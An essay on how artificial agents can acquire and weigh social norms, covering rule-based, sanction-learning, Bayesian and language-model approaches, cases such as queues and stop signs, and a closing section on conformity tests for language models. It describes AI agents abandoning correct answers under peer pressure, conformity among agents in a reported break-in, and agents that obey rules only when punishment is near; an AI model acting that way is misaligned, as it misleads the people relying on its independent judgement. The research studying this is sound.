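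## Giving an artificial agent knowledge of norms

Artificial agents need some knowledge of norms before they act, and ideally a way to add to it afterwards. A forecaster who finds no survey of a norm can commission one, but a delivery robot at an empty crossing at night has to decide immediately whether to cross on red, and its makers probably never asked residents what they think of robots that do. Software that answers letters or negotiates prices for someone is in the same position.

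Researchers have tried several ways to supply it:

| Method | What the agent stores | What it learns | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Rules tied to contexts | Nothing, until someone edits the rules | It meets a case that nobody wrote down |
| Learning from sanctions | A network that predicts what the group will punish | Which conduct draws punishment | It takes silence for approval |
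| Bayesian inference | A list of possible rules, each with a probability | Which rules best explain what others do | It mistakes regularities for rules |
| Language model | Patterns in text, with no separate list of norms | How people write about conduct | It makes societies look too similar |

### What there is to detect

Bicchieri defines a social norm by people's beliefs and preferences, which a robot cannot observe. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) instead defines it by conduct and reactions to that conduct.

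They begin with conventions, which they define, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the telephone with "hello" because other people do, and they would have a reason to change if everyone else switched to another word. A good way of holding a hammer is not a convention, even if every carpenter learned it from another, because it would still be a good grip if nobody else used it.

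Leibo and colleagues turn this into a test. Suppose we could edit an agent's memory so that everyone it remembers saying "hello" had said "duck duck duck" instead. If the agent is sensitive to convention, it will greet people with "duck duck duck", and the more of its memories we edit, the more likely this becomes. This is only a thought experiment for a person, but a programmer can do it to some artificial agents.

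In their theory, a sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. The term covers more than rewards and penalties, because the person being judged may never hear of the sanction. If a woman tells her friends that the president behaved appallingly, the president loses nothing, but her friends learn how people like them expect a president to behave.

Under this definition, conduct is normative when most of society shares a conventional pattern of sanctioning that encourages it or discourages the alternative. In a town where people cross on red but frown at others who do it, waiting is a norm even though few people wait. The definition also includes rules that people enforce but privately think are silly. This suits a robot that only has to predict who will disapprove of its conduct, but not one that has to learn what people want.

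### Writing the rules down

The most direct approach is for people to write the rules themselves. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and colleagues have proposed tying norms to contexts, so that a robot that recognises a library calls up the rules for libraries and ignores those for football grounds.

A machine needs these rules in a more explicit form than people do. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) gives examples from a simulated village. A prohibition consists of an action and an outcome that the action must not have, such as stepping onto a square that contains apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 percent polluted must clean it within 20 time steps.

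Written rules have the advantage that anyone can read them, object to them and correct them. Their main weakness is that they have to cover so many cases. A survey that combines 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations produces 555 combinations, and covering 90 societies would take nearly 50,000, even without accounting for whether the people involved are strangers or relatives. Some norms are also hard to write down. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation, where people agree on when a person is too close but have no shared wording for the rule.

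Written rules also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the same worry about agents that learn norms from stories, since children's books from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. The problem is at least as bad for written rules, which stay in force until somebody changes them.

### Learning from who gets punished

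An agent that learns from sanctions doesn't need anyone to write down the norm. It only needs to see how people react.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, ran a simulated game in which agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The agents learned by trial and error, and because the poison took effect only after a delay, they struggled to learn which berry had harmed them. A taboo on a poisonous berry helped because the other agents punished any agent that ate it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made the agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved their results in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because the second taboo gave them more violations to practise on.

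In a 2022 paper, Köster's team specified by hand what counted as a violation. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had the agents learn this as well. Their method works as follows:

1. Any agent can hit a nearby agent with a beam that freezes it for a while.
2. Every agent receives a record of all these punishments. The record also includes every occasion when an agent could have punished another and did not, which counts as approval.
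3. From this record, each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates how likely the group is to punish.
4. An agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50 percent or more. It pays a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing at other times.

In one game, the agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so everyone would eat better if they all planted the same one. But half the agents got double the reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all preferred eating to planting. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour and earned more. They did not punish noticeably more often than other groups, so they must have gained from punishing different things.

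Sometimes a group settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early and punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it. The agents also did worse when each learned only from punishments it had seen itself, though still better than without a classifier.

The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after a fixed time, because when they let them continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. Earnings may have fallen because punishment had eliminated the forbidden behaviour, so the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden. Freezing a classifier prevents this, but it would also prevent an agent from detecting that a norm has changed.

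I think counting silence as approval would cause even more trouble among people. When Lanfear's team staged littering in Seattle, somebody objected in only 4.5 percent of trials. A classifier trained on those trials would estimate the chance of disapproval at far below the 50 percent threshold, so the agent would classify littering as something people in Seattle approve of.

Sanctions can also be ambiguous. Agents in the berry game sometimes used the beam just to get a rival out of the way, and Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers honk to warn one another as well as to complain. Stating the norm can help, since *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment increases cooperation when people combine it with a message about the norm.

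### What one reproach is worth

Bayes' rule handles silence better because it weighs each observation by how likely it would be with and without a norm.

Suppose the robot at the crossing doesn't know whether the town has a norm of waiting at red lights, so it starts with even odds. It assumes that 90 percent of people wait if there is a norm, and that 60 percent wait out of habit or caution if there is none. It then watches ten people, and eight wait.

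Each person who waits multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each person who crosses multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The odds after ten people are therefore

1.5⁸ × 0.25² ≈ 1.6,

which is a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. The robot has watched ten people and is only slightly better informed than before.

Now a bystander scolds one of the two people who crossed. Suppose the chance of seeing this is 0.3 if there is a norm and 0.02 if there is none, since a few people will scold anybody. The scolding multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.3/0.02, or 15, which brings them to about 24 and the probability to about 0.96. Watching nearly seven more people wait would raise the odds by the same amount.

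If nobody had said anything, the odds would have changed by a factor of 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71, and the probability would have fallen only to 0.53. Silence is weak evidence because people usually keep quiet even when they disapprove.

How often people do something is a poor guide to whether a norm requires it, because people do many common things for other reasons. If 80 percent of people would wait without a norm, seeing eight out of ten wait lowers the probability that a norm exists from 0.5 to 0.39. A reproach is more informative because people seldom scold others for breaking a habit. In the terms used for human norms, the robot learns about empirical expectations from the count and about normative expectations from the reproach.

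This advantage depends on recognising a reproach correctly. If the bystander may only have been warning the pedestrian about a car, the robot should assign a probability much higher than 0.02 to hearing such a shout when there is no norm. If that probability is 0.15, the shout only doubles the odds that the norm exists, and the probability of the norm rises to 0.76.

### Inferring the rules that a group shares

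The robot considered a single rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had an agent consider 68 at once, using only other agents' conduct and no sanctions.

In a simulated village, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A newcomer watches three experienced agents who follow five norms, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to give the cleaner apples in return. It assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a set of norms that they all know. If a hungry agent avoids a tree full of apples, a rule against taking those apples explains this much better than self-interest alone, so the newcomer considers that rule more likely.

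The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 time steps, whereas trial-and-error methods can need millions. It was faster partly because it was given a set of 68 possible norms, and it could never discover a norm outside that set.

The newcomer agent missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, giving it an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to deliver the apples and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that there was no such duty. People distinguish between a debtor who can't find his creditor and one who doesn't think he owes anything, but the agent had no way to tell them apart.

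The newcomer also accepted far too many rules. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were real, or about four correct rules and nine false ones. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The cleaner always cleaned the river before it got that dirty, so no agent had ever had the chance to break this supposed rule. The newcomer also judged each rule separately, so evidence for a rule about a river that is 30 percent dirty could be counted again for a rule about one that is 40 percent dirty.

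A few reproaches would probably have removed many of these false rules, since only breaking a real norm, not departing from an accidental regularity, would have drawn a reproach. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that their framework could include sanctions, which would give agents both evidence of a norm and a reason to follow it.

Some norms also died out when the researchers replaced old agents with new ones. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a young cleaner had just one older cleaner to learn from. In another experiment, agents that started without norms converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose.

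### Asking a language model

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers in text, and it is the basis of most current AI assistants and agents. It can learn norms from the great deal that people have written about what is rude, kind or shocking, so nobody has to give it a list of possible rules. Leibo and colleagues mention an old puzzle about how a cleaning robot could learn to throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. A language model can already infer that somebody probably wants the phone back, though researchers once expected this distinction to be hard to specify.

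Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested language models' knowledge of norms on 555 everyday scenarios in the United States, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

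OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants. Its successor, GPT-5, came closer than 99.1 percent of them. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates. After rounding, GPT-4.5 came closer than 99.6 percent of participants, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8 percent.

These percentages make the models look better than they are, because the models had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. Someone who rates singing on a bus at 7 when the average is 3 may know that most people dislike it. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness largely reflects a shared standard, not just a personal preference. That is partly true, but a fairer comparison would pay people to guess the average, much as Krupka and Weber paid their respondents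 to match one another. The models' small average error is better evidence of what they can do.

The models shared some of their largest mistakes. Americans rated reading in church at 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymns and prayers, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and models from Anthropic and Google underestimated it too. All the models also underrated mumbling at the movies, which sounds bad but is the most considerate way to talk there. Different models' errors were positively correlated, at between 0.29 and 0.60, so having a second model check the first helps an agent less than it would if their errors were independent.

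Rating an act is also easier than deciding what to do about a complicated problem. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme in which a panel of guests advises listeners. One listener, for example, had found out that her partner was quietly meeting his former girlfriend. The paper compares the panel's suggestions with free-form advice from language models. Advice from a fairly small Mistral model matched the panel's most closely.

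I would not conclude that this model knows Danish norms best. One of the two measures divides the number of shared suggestions by all the suggestions the panel and the model made, which lowers the score of a model that offers many options. If the panel makes 8 suggestions, a model that makes 8 and shares 3 scores 3/16, or 0.19, while one that makes 16 and shares 4 scores 4/24, or 0.17. The guests also speak in public and want to entertain, so their advice may differ from what Danes would tell a friend.

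### One country's norms for everyone

A model that estimates American norms well may still fail elsewhere. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate ratings of 150 scenarios in the 90 societies of the Global Study of Everyday Norms:

| Model | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the measured spread | Average correlation with the measured differences |
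|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the actual ratings did. The correlations were also low, so the estimates were a poor guide to which societies are stricter about a given act. When one society's rating is a full point higher than another's, GPT-5's estimate is on average only about 0.13 points higher (0.27 × 0.49).

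The best guess at how far a society differs from the average is about half the difference that the model reports, even though real ratings vary more between societies than the model's do. When GPT-5 places a society one point above the average, the society's true rating is on average only about 0.55 points above (0.27/0.49), because so much of what the model reports is error. Doubling the reported differences to make up for the model's smaller variation would therefore make the estimates worse.

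The models' estimates for a given society were off by 0.68 to 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Ratings in the same society typically changed by about 0.4 points over 20 years, so an agent with access to an old local survey should probably trust it over any of these models. Newer models may do better, but a designer should check this before relying on them.

The models were more accurate about kissing and flirting than about talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about other countries' attitudes to kissing in public. Asking in the local language helped a little. But none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

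When the researchers didn't name a society, the models' answers were closest, or nearly closest, to those they gave for the United States. An agent that never asks where its user lives may therefore apply a version of American norms without anyone choosing them.

Part of the mismatch could come from the survey, because its samples were not representative and about 70 percent of participants were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Correcting for chance variation in the surveys and the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

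### Predicting what happens after a violation

An agent that gives advice or settles disputes also needs to know how people will react when someone breaks a norm. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 Americans about 450 violations, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. Participants said how the violator and various observers would feel, what the observers would do, and what they should do. Their expectations depended strongly on who was watching:

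| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the violator |
|---|---|---|
| Relative or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Colleague or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The six language models in the study predicted too much punishment, including gossip and verbal confrontation. Some, including the three commercial models, expected more inaction from strangers, but the models generally matched people's answers less well as the observer became more distant. When the researchers asked what observers *should* do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

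The models also predicted shame and guilt less often than people did. These two emotions made up about 19 percent of the feelings that people expected relatives and close friends to have, compared with 4 to 11 percent in the models' answers. A mother who feels ashamed of what her son did may apologise to his victim, and an agent that predicts only anger will not anticipate the apology.

These comparisons use what people expect observers to do, not what observers actually do. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate punishment too, in which case the models' estimates are even less accurate. Some scenarios had only three raters, and all the participants were recruited to judge American situations. Rules about who may punish whom vary substantially between societies, as *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out.

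Expecting too much punishment can also lead an agent to miss a norm. In the crossing example, the robot assumed a 0.3 chance of seeing a reproach if a norm existed. If it had instead used a figure of 0.8, taken from a model that overestimates how harsh people are, it would respond to silence by lowering its probability of a norm from 0.62 to 0.25 rather than to 0.53. It would then cross in front of people who disapprove but say nothing.

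### From knowing a norm to acting on it

An agent can estimate a norm perfectly and still ignore it. In Krupka and Weber's formula, the rating of an action affects what a person does only through γ, the weight that the person gives to acting appropriately. If γ is zero, knowing the ratings better does not change the person's choice.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate the two explicitly. Their agents multiply the probability that an action breaks a norm by a penalty the designer sets, and subtract the result from the action's value. Suppose waiting at the light loses the robot 1 unit of value and the designer sets the penalty at 5. If the probability that crossing breaks a norm is 0.62, the expected penalty is 3.1, so the robot waits. If the designer sets the penalty at 1.5, the expected penalty is 0.93 and the robot crosses. After the reproach, the expected penalty rises to 1.44, and the robot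 waits again.

Making this calculation for every possible set of norms would have taken too long, so the agents in the experiments used simpler methods. Some followed a rule once its probability passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot would cross before the reproach and wait after it, whatever the penalty for a violation. Other agents picked a set of rules at random every ten steps, choosing the more probable ones more often. These agents sometimes gave up on a long task halfway because the rule requiring it had dropped out of the set, which may be one reason obligations faded.

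The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built get a bonus for punishing as the group does, but none for complying. They comply because they learn to avoid the beam that other agents use to punish. If such an agent could tell when nobody was near enough to punish it, it would have no reason to keep the rule, much like a person who obeys only out of fear.

The studies of language models do not test conduct of this kind. A model that correctly estimates how Americans feel about shouting in a library has had no opportunity to follow or break that norm itself. Even when a model gives advice, as in the Danish study, someone else has to act on it and live with the consequences.

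Designers can also enforce a norm from outside the agent. According to *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, a controller can block forbidden actions, or the designer can attach rewards and penalties to the agent's actions. Blocking is more reliable if the rule is right, but it doesn't settle whether the norm deserves to be followed. Blocking also works only for prohibitions. A controller can keep the robot off the road while the light is red, but blocking actions will not make it help a pedestrian who has fallen.

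## Deciding when an agent should follow what others do

A robot may be programmed with every local norm, and with the weight its designer chose for each, and still follow norms that it ought to break. If most people cross on red, or expect strangers to wait, the designer still has to decide whether that gives the robot any reason to conform. Philosophers have asked this question mainly about humans. Machines may have no duties of their own, but the people who build and use them do, so the reasons that apply to people also bear on how a machine should act.

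### Why others' conduct might matter

Doing what others do is sometimes safer, as with keeping to the right on the road. It would be safer even if other drivers kept right out of habit and never blamed anyone for driving on the left.

People also plan around what they expect others to do. A pedestrian steps off the kerb because she expects the approaching car to stop, and a waiter may have counted on his tips to pay the rent. Fairness can be another reason to do what others do, since someone who uses roads and hospitals but pays no tax takes advantage of those who do pay.

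Others may also know something that the agent does not. If a delivery robot sees everybody walk round one stretch of pavement, it should suspect ice that its camera can't detect. Once the robot has tested the surface itself, it no longer has this reason to follow them. Inferences from common behaviour are also weak when people are copying one another or serving their own interests. If most drivers speed down a street, that is very little evidence that speeding is safe for the children who live there.

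None of these reasons is about the norm itself. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, Valentini (2024) points out that each reason can stop applying while the norm stays in force. Running a red light on an empty road endangers nobody, and a waiter who knows that a customer never tips isn't counting on a tip from him. One might conclude that norms never matter morally in their own right, a position she calls the deflationary view.

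Valentini rejects it. On her account, a norm exists when enough people believe in a requirement and are committed to having it guide everyone's behaviour, much as people commit themselves to a religion or a career. She argues that respecting people as agents includes a duty to respect their commitments, provided that the commitment is authentic and morally permissible and that respecting it is not too burdensome. The duty is stronger the more the commitment matters to the person's life, but other considerations can still outweigh it.

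Valentini's best example, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, is a family on a campsite who use their absent neighbours' grill, clean it and put it back without the neighbours ever noticing. Nobody has lost anything, yet the family seems to have done something slightly wrong. Valentini thinks that only the actual rule about property explains the wrong, because a society could just as well have a rule that allows harmless borrowing. A defender of the deflationary view could answer that the family risked damaging someone else's grill. They did, but many people would probably still object if the grill were indestructible.

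Valentini also describes her German father-in-law, who stopped at a red light late at night with no car, person or camera in sight. She admits this case supports her view less, because most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on.

The dispute matters to a designer only when an agent is sure that breaking a norm would not harm, mislead or exploit anyone, and agents seldom have good reason to be that sure.

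### Harmful customs and the gap between "is" and "ought"

Slave societies publicly accepted the rules of slavery, but this did nothing to make them right. The same is true of every custom, because a description of what people do or expect does not, on its own, imply what anyone ought to do.

Valentini's reply is to state the missing premise openly. The argument for waiting one's turn then runs:

1. The people at this bus stop have committed themselves to queuing.
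2. One ought to respect commitments that are authentic, permissible and not too costly to respect.
3. So one ought to queue.

A survey can test the first line but cannot establish the second, which is a moral principle. Slavery does not meet that principle's conditions, and neither do milder cases. For example, a master baker has no duty to let a racist apprentice refuse to serve minority customers, however sincere the apprentice is.

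The authenticity condition deals with people who support a custom that oppresses them. One possible test is whether they would still support it if they reflected on it and nobody punished those who broke it. The requirement of sincere belief also excludes rules that survive only through pluralistic ignorance. Valentini calls such a norm an illusion. In the Saudi experiment, for example, an assistant that hid job advertisements from the men's wives out of respect for local opinion would have been deferring to a view that few of the men held.

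In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt (2024) doubts the second line of the argument. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only a flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. His conviction is sincere and harmless, and humouring him would take almost no effort, but she sees no duty to humour him. She thinks that if there were a reason to, his happiness would be a better candidate than his commitment. She agrees that a shared convention makes a difference, but says that respect for agency doesn't explain why.

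She also argues that the conditions give no guidance. Standing up for a national anthem takes no effort, yet a pacifist may find it a heavy symbolic burden, and the theory has no rule for whose estimate of the burden to use. In the bakery example, the verdict depends on the belief that all people are equal, and respect for the apprentice's agency adds nothing. In her book, Valentini calls this openness to different moral views "a feature, not a bug".

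Nieswandt is right that the conditions cannot replace a moral view. No amount of data about norms can establish which harms count, so an agent's designer has to decide that separately and be ready to defend the decision.

### Five questions to ask in order

The reasons for following a norm, and the objections to them, suggest a procedure:

1. *Is there a norm, or only a habit?* If there is only a habit, such as eating pasta every day in Valentini's Italian example, the agent needs to consider whether departing from it is unsafe or ignores what others know, and can otherwise do as it likes.
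2. *Whom would complying harm, and whom would refusing harm?* If complying does serious harm, the agent should refuse, and then use the remaining questions only to decide how.
3. *Do the people it affects accept it?* Their acceptance counts for little if they would suffer for objecting or are mistaken about what everyone else thinks.
4. *Does the law or the agent's role forbid it?* If every clerk in an office pads expense claims, an accounting program still has no permission to do so.
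5. *Does the norm apply to this agent?* Many rules take for granted that whoever follows them gets tired, owns money or can feel ashamed.

If a norm passes all five tests, the agent should follow it unless the burden of doing so is disproportionate. If the answers are unclear, it should ask someone or choose an act it can undo.

### Joining a queue

A household robot goes to buy bread and finds six people waiting. In Britain, queuing is a norm because people criticise anyone who pushes in. According to Valentini, it may not be a norm at an Italian bus stop, and a robot that insisted on forming a queue there would only get in the way.

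If the robot pushes in, six people wait longer, and queuing hardly harms anyone. The six seem to accept the rule about queuing, and they would probably still accept it if nobody complained about people who broke it, because each of them benefits from it on other days. No law or duty to its owner requires the robot to push in. It should therefore wait, even if everyone in the shop is too polite to stop it.

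People make exceptions, for example for someone with diabetes who urgently needs sugar. A robot collecting medicine for a patient in danger could explain this and ask to go first. Asking is better than deciding alone, since it lets the people who would have to wait longer decide whether to make the exception.

Applying the queueing norm to a machine is complicated. A queue is fair partly because everyone in it gives up their own time. A robot can stand outside a ticket office all night without using any of its owner's time, and a rich person could send ten of them. Each robot would follow the rule but defeat its purpose. A better rule might let a robot hold one place for one person, and only during the hours when people would normally wait, but somebody has to propose it and see whether others accept it.

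### Rolling through a stop sign

Suppose eight out of ten drivers at a junction slow down for the stop sign without fully stopping, and a self-driving car has learned to drive from recordings of them. If the car only imitates those drivers, it will also go through without fully stopping.

The car should stop, partly because the law requires it. The recordings show that drivers roll through, but nobody thinks they *ought* to, so rolling is only a habit. It saves the passenger a few seconds and puts the risk on pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to it. A driver behind may expect the car to keep moving and run into it, but the car can address this by braking early and gently instead of rolling through.

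An empty junction at three in the morning is a harder case, because the law is almost the only reason left to comply. Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, objects that Valentini's principle supports only "strikingly weak" requirements to obey the law, and that explaining stronger ones requires considerations independent of the law. At least two such considerations apply to a self-driving car: errors and trust.

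Suppose a car wrongly concludes that a junction is empty once in 100,000 times. A driver who was wrong equally often and passed ten stop signs a day would make this mistake about once in 27 years. A company with 100,000 cars, each passing as many stop signs, would make it about ten times a day. The risk at each junction is the same, but the driver can reasonably expect to go decades without making the mistake, while the company's engineers know that they are choosing ten dangerous mistakes a day to save a few seconds per stop.

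Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, use a mathematical model to explain why societies make drivers stop at red lights even on empty roads. Trust matters here because other people can't see why a driver failed to stop. People in the model sometimes have a good excuse for not contributing to a common good, but others cannot reliably tell a good excuse from a false one. Under a flexible norm, they go on trusting anyone who seems to have an excuse, while under a rigid norm they stop trusting anyone who fails to contribute, whatever the reason.

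In the model's illustrative figures, contributing normally lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and gives others 0.75. In hardship it lowers his payoff by 2, so contributing then does more harm than good. Being trusted by the next partner is worth 2. If a lazy person can pass for someone in hardship 40 percent of the time, shirking loses him an average of 1.2 in trust under the flexible norm (60 percent of 2) and the full 2 under the rigid norm. Suppose he values a gain tomorrow at a third of the same gain today. He contributes under the rigid norm, because a third of 2 is 0.67, which is more than the 0.5 he gives up by contributing. Under the flexible norm he shirks, because a third of 1.2 is only 0.4.

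Under the rigid norm, some people contribute even in hardship. Each time they do, the group loses 1.25 (2 minus 0.75), as much as it gains from five ordinary contributions. Lie-Panis and colleagues conclude that flexible norms are more efficient where trust is secure, as among friends, and that rigid norms can keep cooperation going where trust is weak, as among strangers.

The model is about people and contains no data from real societies, but its reasoning fits the car quite well because the car deals almost entirely with strangers. A pedestrian who sees it roll through a stop sign cannot tell whether it had checked the junction or missed the sign, and her distrust may extend to every car of that make. The car does keep a record of what its sensors detected. The pedestrian cannot see that record, but an investigator could use it later to check the car's excuse, which is seldom possible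 with people's excuses. Such records would make case-by-case judgement safer for conduct that someone reviews afterwards, such as an agent's handling of a company's accounts.

A rigid rule can also have exceptions, provided that bystanders can verify them. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that people will accommodate hardships they can see. Their example is that women in late pregnancy often get a seat on the bus, while women in early pregnancy seldom do. By the same reasoning, a car could pass a stop sign when a police officer waves it through, but not because it has calculated that nobody is coming.

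### Serving one group last

A robot serves meals in a large household where the women eat after the men. Relatives scold anyone who changes the order, so eating in that order is a norm.

The harm depends on how much food is left. If the dishes come back half empty, the women go hungry. Even when there is plenty, they may take eating last as a sign that they matter less.

The women may say they accept the custom. Valentini mentions South Asian women who support norms that put their husbands' and sons' nutrition before their own, and commentators who consider this support coerced because the women formed it under oppressive conditions. A robot can't determine over dinner whether the women's acceptance is coerced, but its makers could ask women privately, using a method that hides individual answers, as the researchers in Saudi Arabia did with men. Even if most of the women sincerely approved,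 their approval would not commit the others.

On Valentini's account, a custom that ranks some people below others deserves no respect, for the same reason that caste rules deserve none. Even so, if the robot openly defied the custom by serving the women first, the men might take out their anger on the women. The robot could instead divide the food into equal portions before anyone sits down. This would prevent the hunger, which is the more serious harm, and leave the women to decide whether to challenge the serving order. In a restaurant the robot would have less reason to compromise, because the owner can instruct it to serve customers in order of arrival.

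A family that serves its guests first and itself last would look much the same on video. But the hosts chose the arrangement, will be served first when they visit others, and are not thought less of for eating late. An agent that learned only from the order in which people eat could not tell the two households apart.

### Whether people hold machines to the same norms

People may apply a norm differently to a machine than to a person, even when both do the same thing. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with Krupka and Weber's method. They had 1,153 people in Britain rate 11 ways of dividing £10 with someone who has no say. Half rated a person's choices, and half rated the choices of a language model to which the person had delegated the decision.

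Both groups rated the even split as the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the 11 divisions lower when the model made them:

| Amount given to the other person | Change in rating when a language model decides (scale from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 |
| £10 | +0.07 |

(The last two differences could be due to chance.)

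These ratings give the model no reason to divide the money differently. In Krupka and Weber's formula, only the differences between the available options matter. In their data, the even split scored 1.67 points above keeping everything. If that gap were the same for the person here, it would be about 1.57 for the model, since the rating of the even split falls by 0.20 and the rating of keeping everything by 0.10, and the case for sharing would be slightly weaker.

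The lower ratings matter more for whether the model should make the decision at all. An even split is just as fair when a machine chooses it, so its lower rating suggests that people object to something else, perhaps to the person who handed the decision over. The experiment cannot confirm this because nobody rated a person who delegated to another human. In the meantime, an assistant that can ask its user how to divide the money has a good reason to do so.

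In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject an offer when rejecting it leaves both sides with nothing. They thought turning down an offer was about as appropriate for a language model acting on a person's behalf as for a person. They rated rejecting an offer of more than half the money as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people don't want a machine to be too generous with its user's money. However, participants were rating conduct, and in an earlier experiment that Niszczota and Antoniou cite, people were *less* likely to reject generous offers from an AI system. Both samples also came from rich Western countries.

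Much also depends on the machine's role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, extend their work on what people owe a partner, a boss or a roommate to AI systems that act as tutors, assistants or companions. They imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This would seem like a fault in a mental health app but might be a sensible limit for a mathematics tutor, though the user could still feel hurt.

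An AI system can't simply copy the norms of a human role, because it differs from the person who would normally fill that role. Earp and colleagues point out that it doesn't get tired and probably lacks conscious experience. People avoid ringing a friend at three in the morning because the friend needs sleep, a reason that doesn't apply to a chatbot. But if a friend's need for sleep also keeps someone from depending on him too much, a chatbot that is always available removes that protection. Its designer would then have to set a similar limit, but for the user's sake rather than the friend's.

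The company that makes a chatbot also shapes what it does. People expect a friend to tell them when they would be better off spending time with somebody else. If a companion app's maker earns more the longer users stay, it has an incentive not to let the app tell them this. Presenting the app as a friend anyway encourages users to expect advice that the maker may not intend the app to give.

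## Testing whether an artificial agent is swayed by its peers

An agent may follow others even when its designer did not intend it to. This matters most where agents work in groups. Suppose five agents review a change to a company's software. Four approve it, and the fifth notices a fault. If the fifth drops its objection because the others approved, the company loses the only correct opinion. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) note in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported strong pressure to conform among the AI agents involved.

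### Asking the same question twice

The usual test adapts Asch's line-matching experiment:

1. The researcher asks a language model a question on its own and keeps only the questions that it answers correctly.
2. In a fresh conversation, where the model cannot see its earlier answer, the researcher asks again but first lists the answers of several peers. All of them give the same wrong answer.
3. The researcher counts how often the model switches to that answer.
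4. The researcher repeats the test with a different number of peers, with one peer who disagrees, or with peers from a different group.

The peers are fictitious, and the researcher writes their answers, as Asch scripted his confederates' answers. This hardly matters in a single round, because a model would also receive real agents' answers as text.

Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly on its own. When it sees its peers' answers, it keeps 66 of its own, adopts the peers' wrong answer on 10 questions and gives a different wrong answer on 4. Its conformity rate is 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The other four errors don't count as conformity, because a longer prompt can cause errors without any social influence.

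Comparing a model's errors with its peers' answers shows how much of the effect comes from the peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On exam questions from 57 subjects, four wrong peers made the models switch on 22.8 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. In about 84 percent of all the cases where models abandoned their answer, they switched to the option the peers had named. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched the peers' option only about a third of the time.

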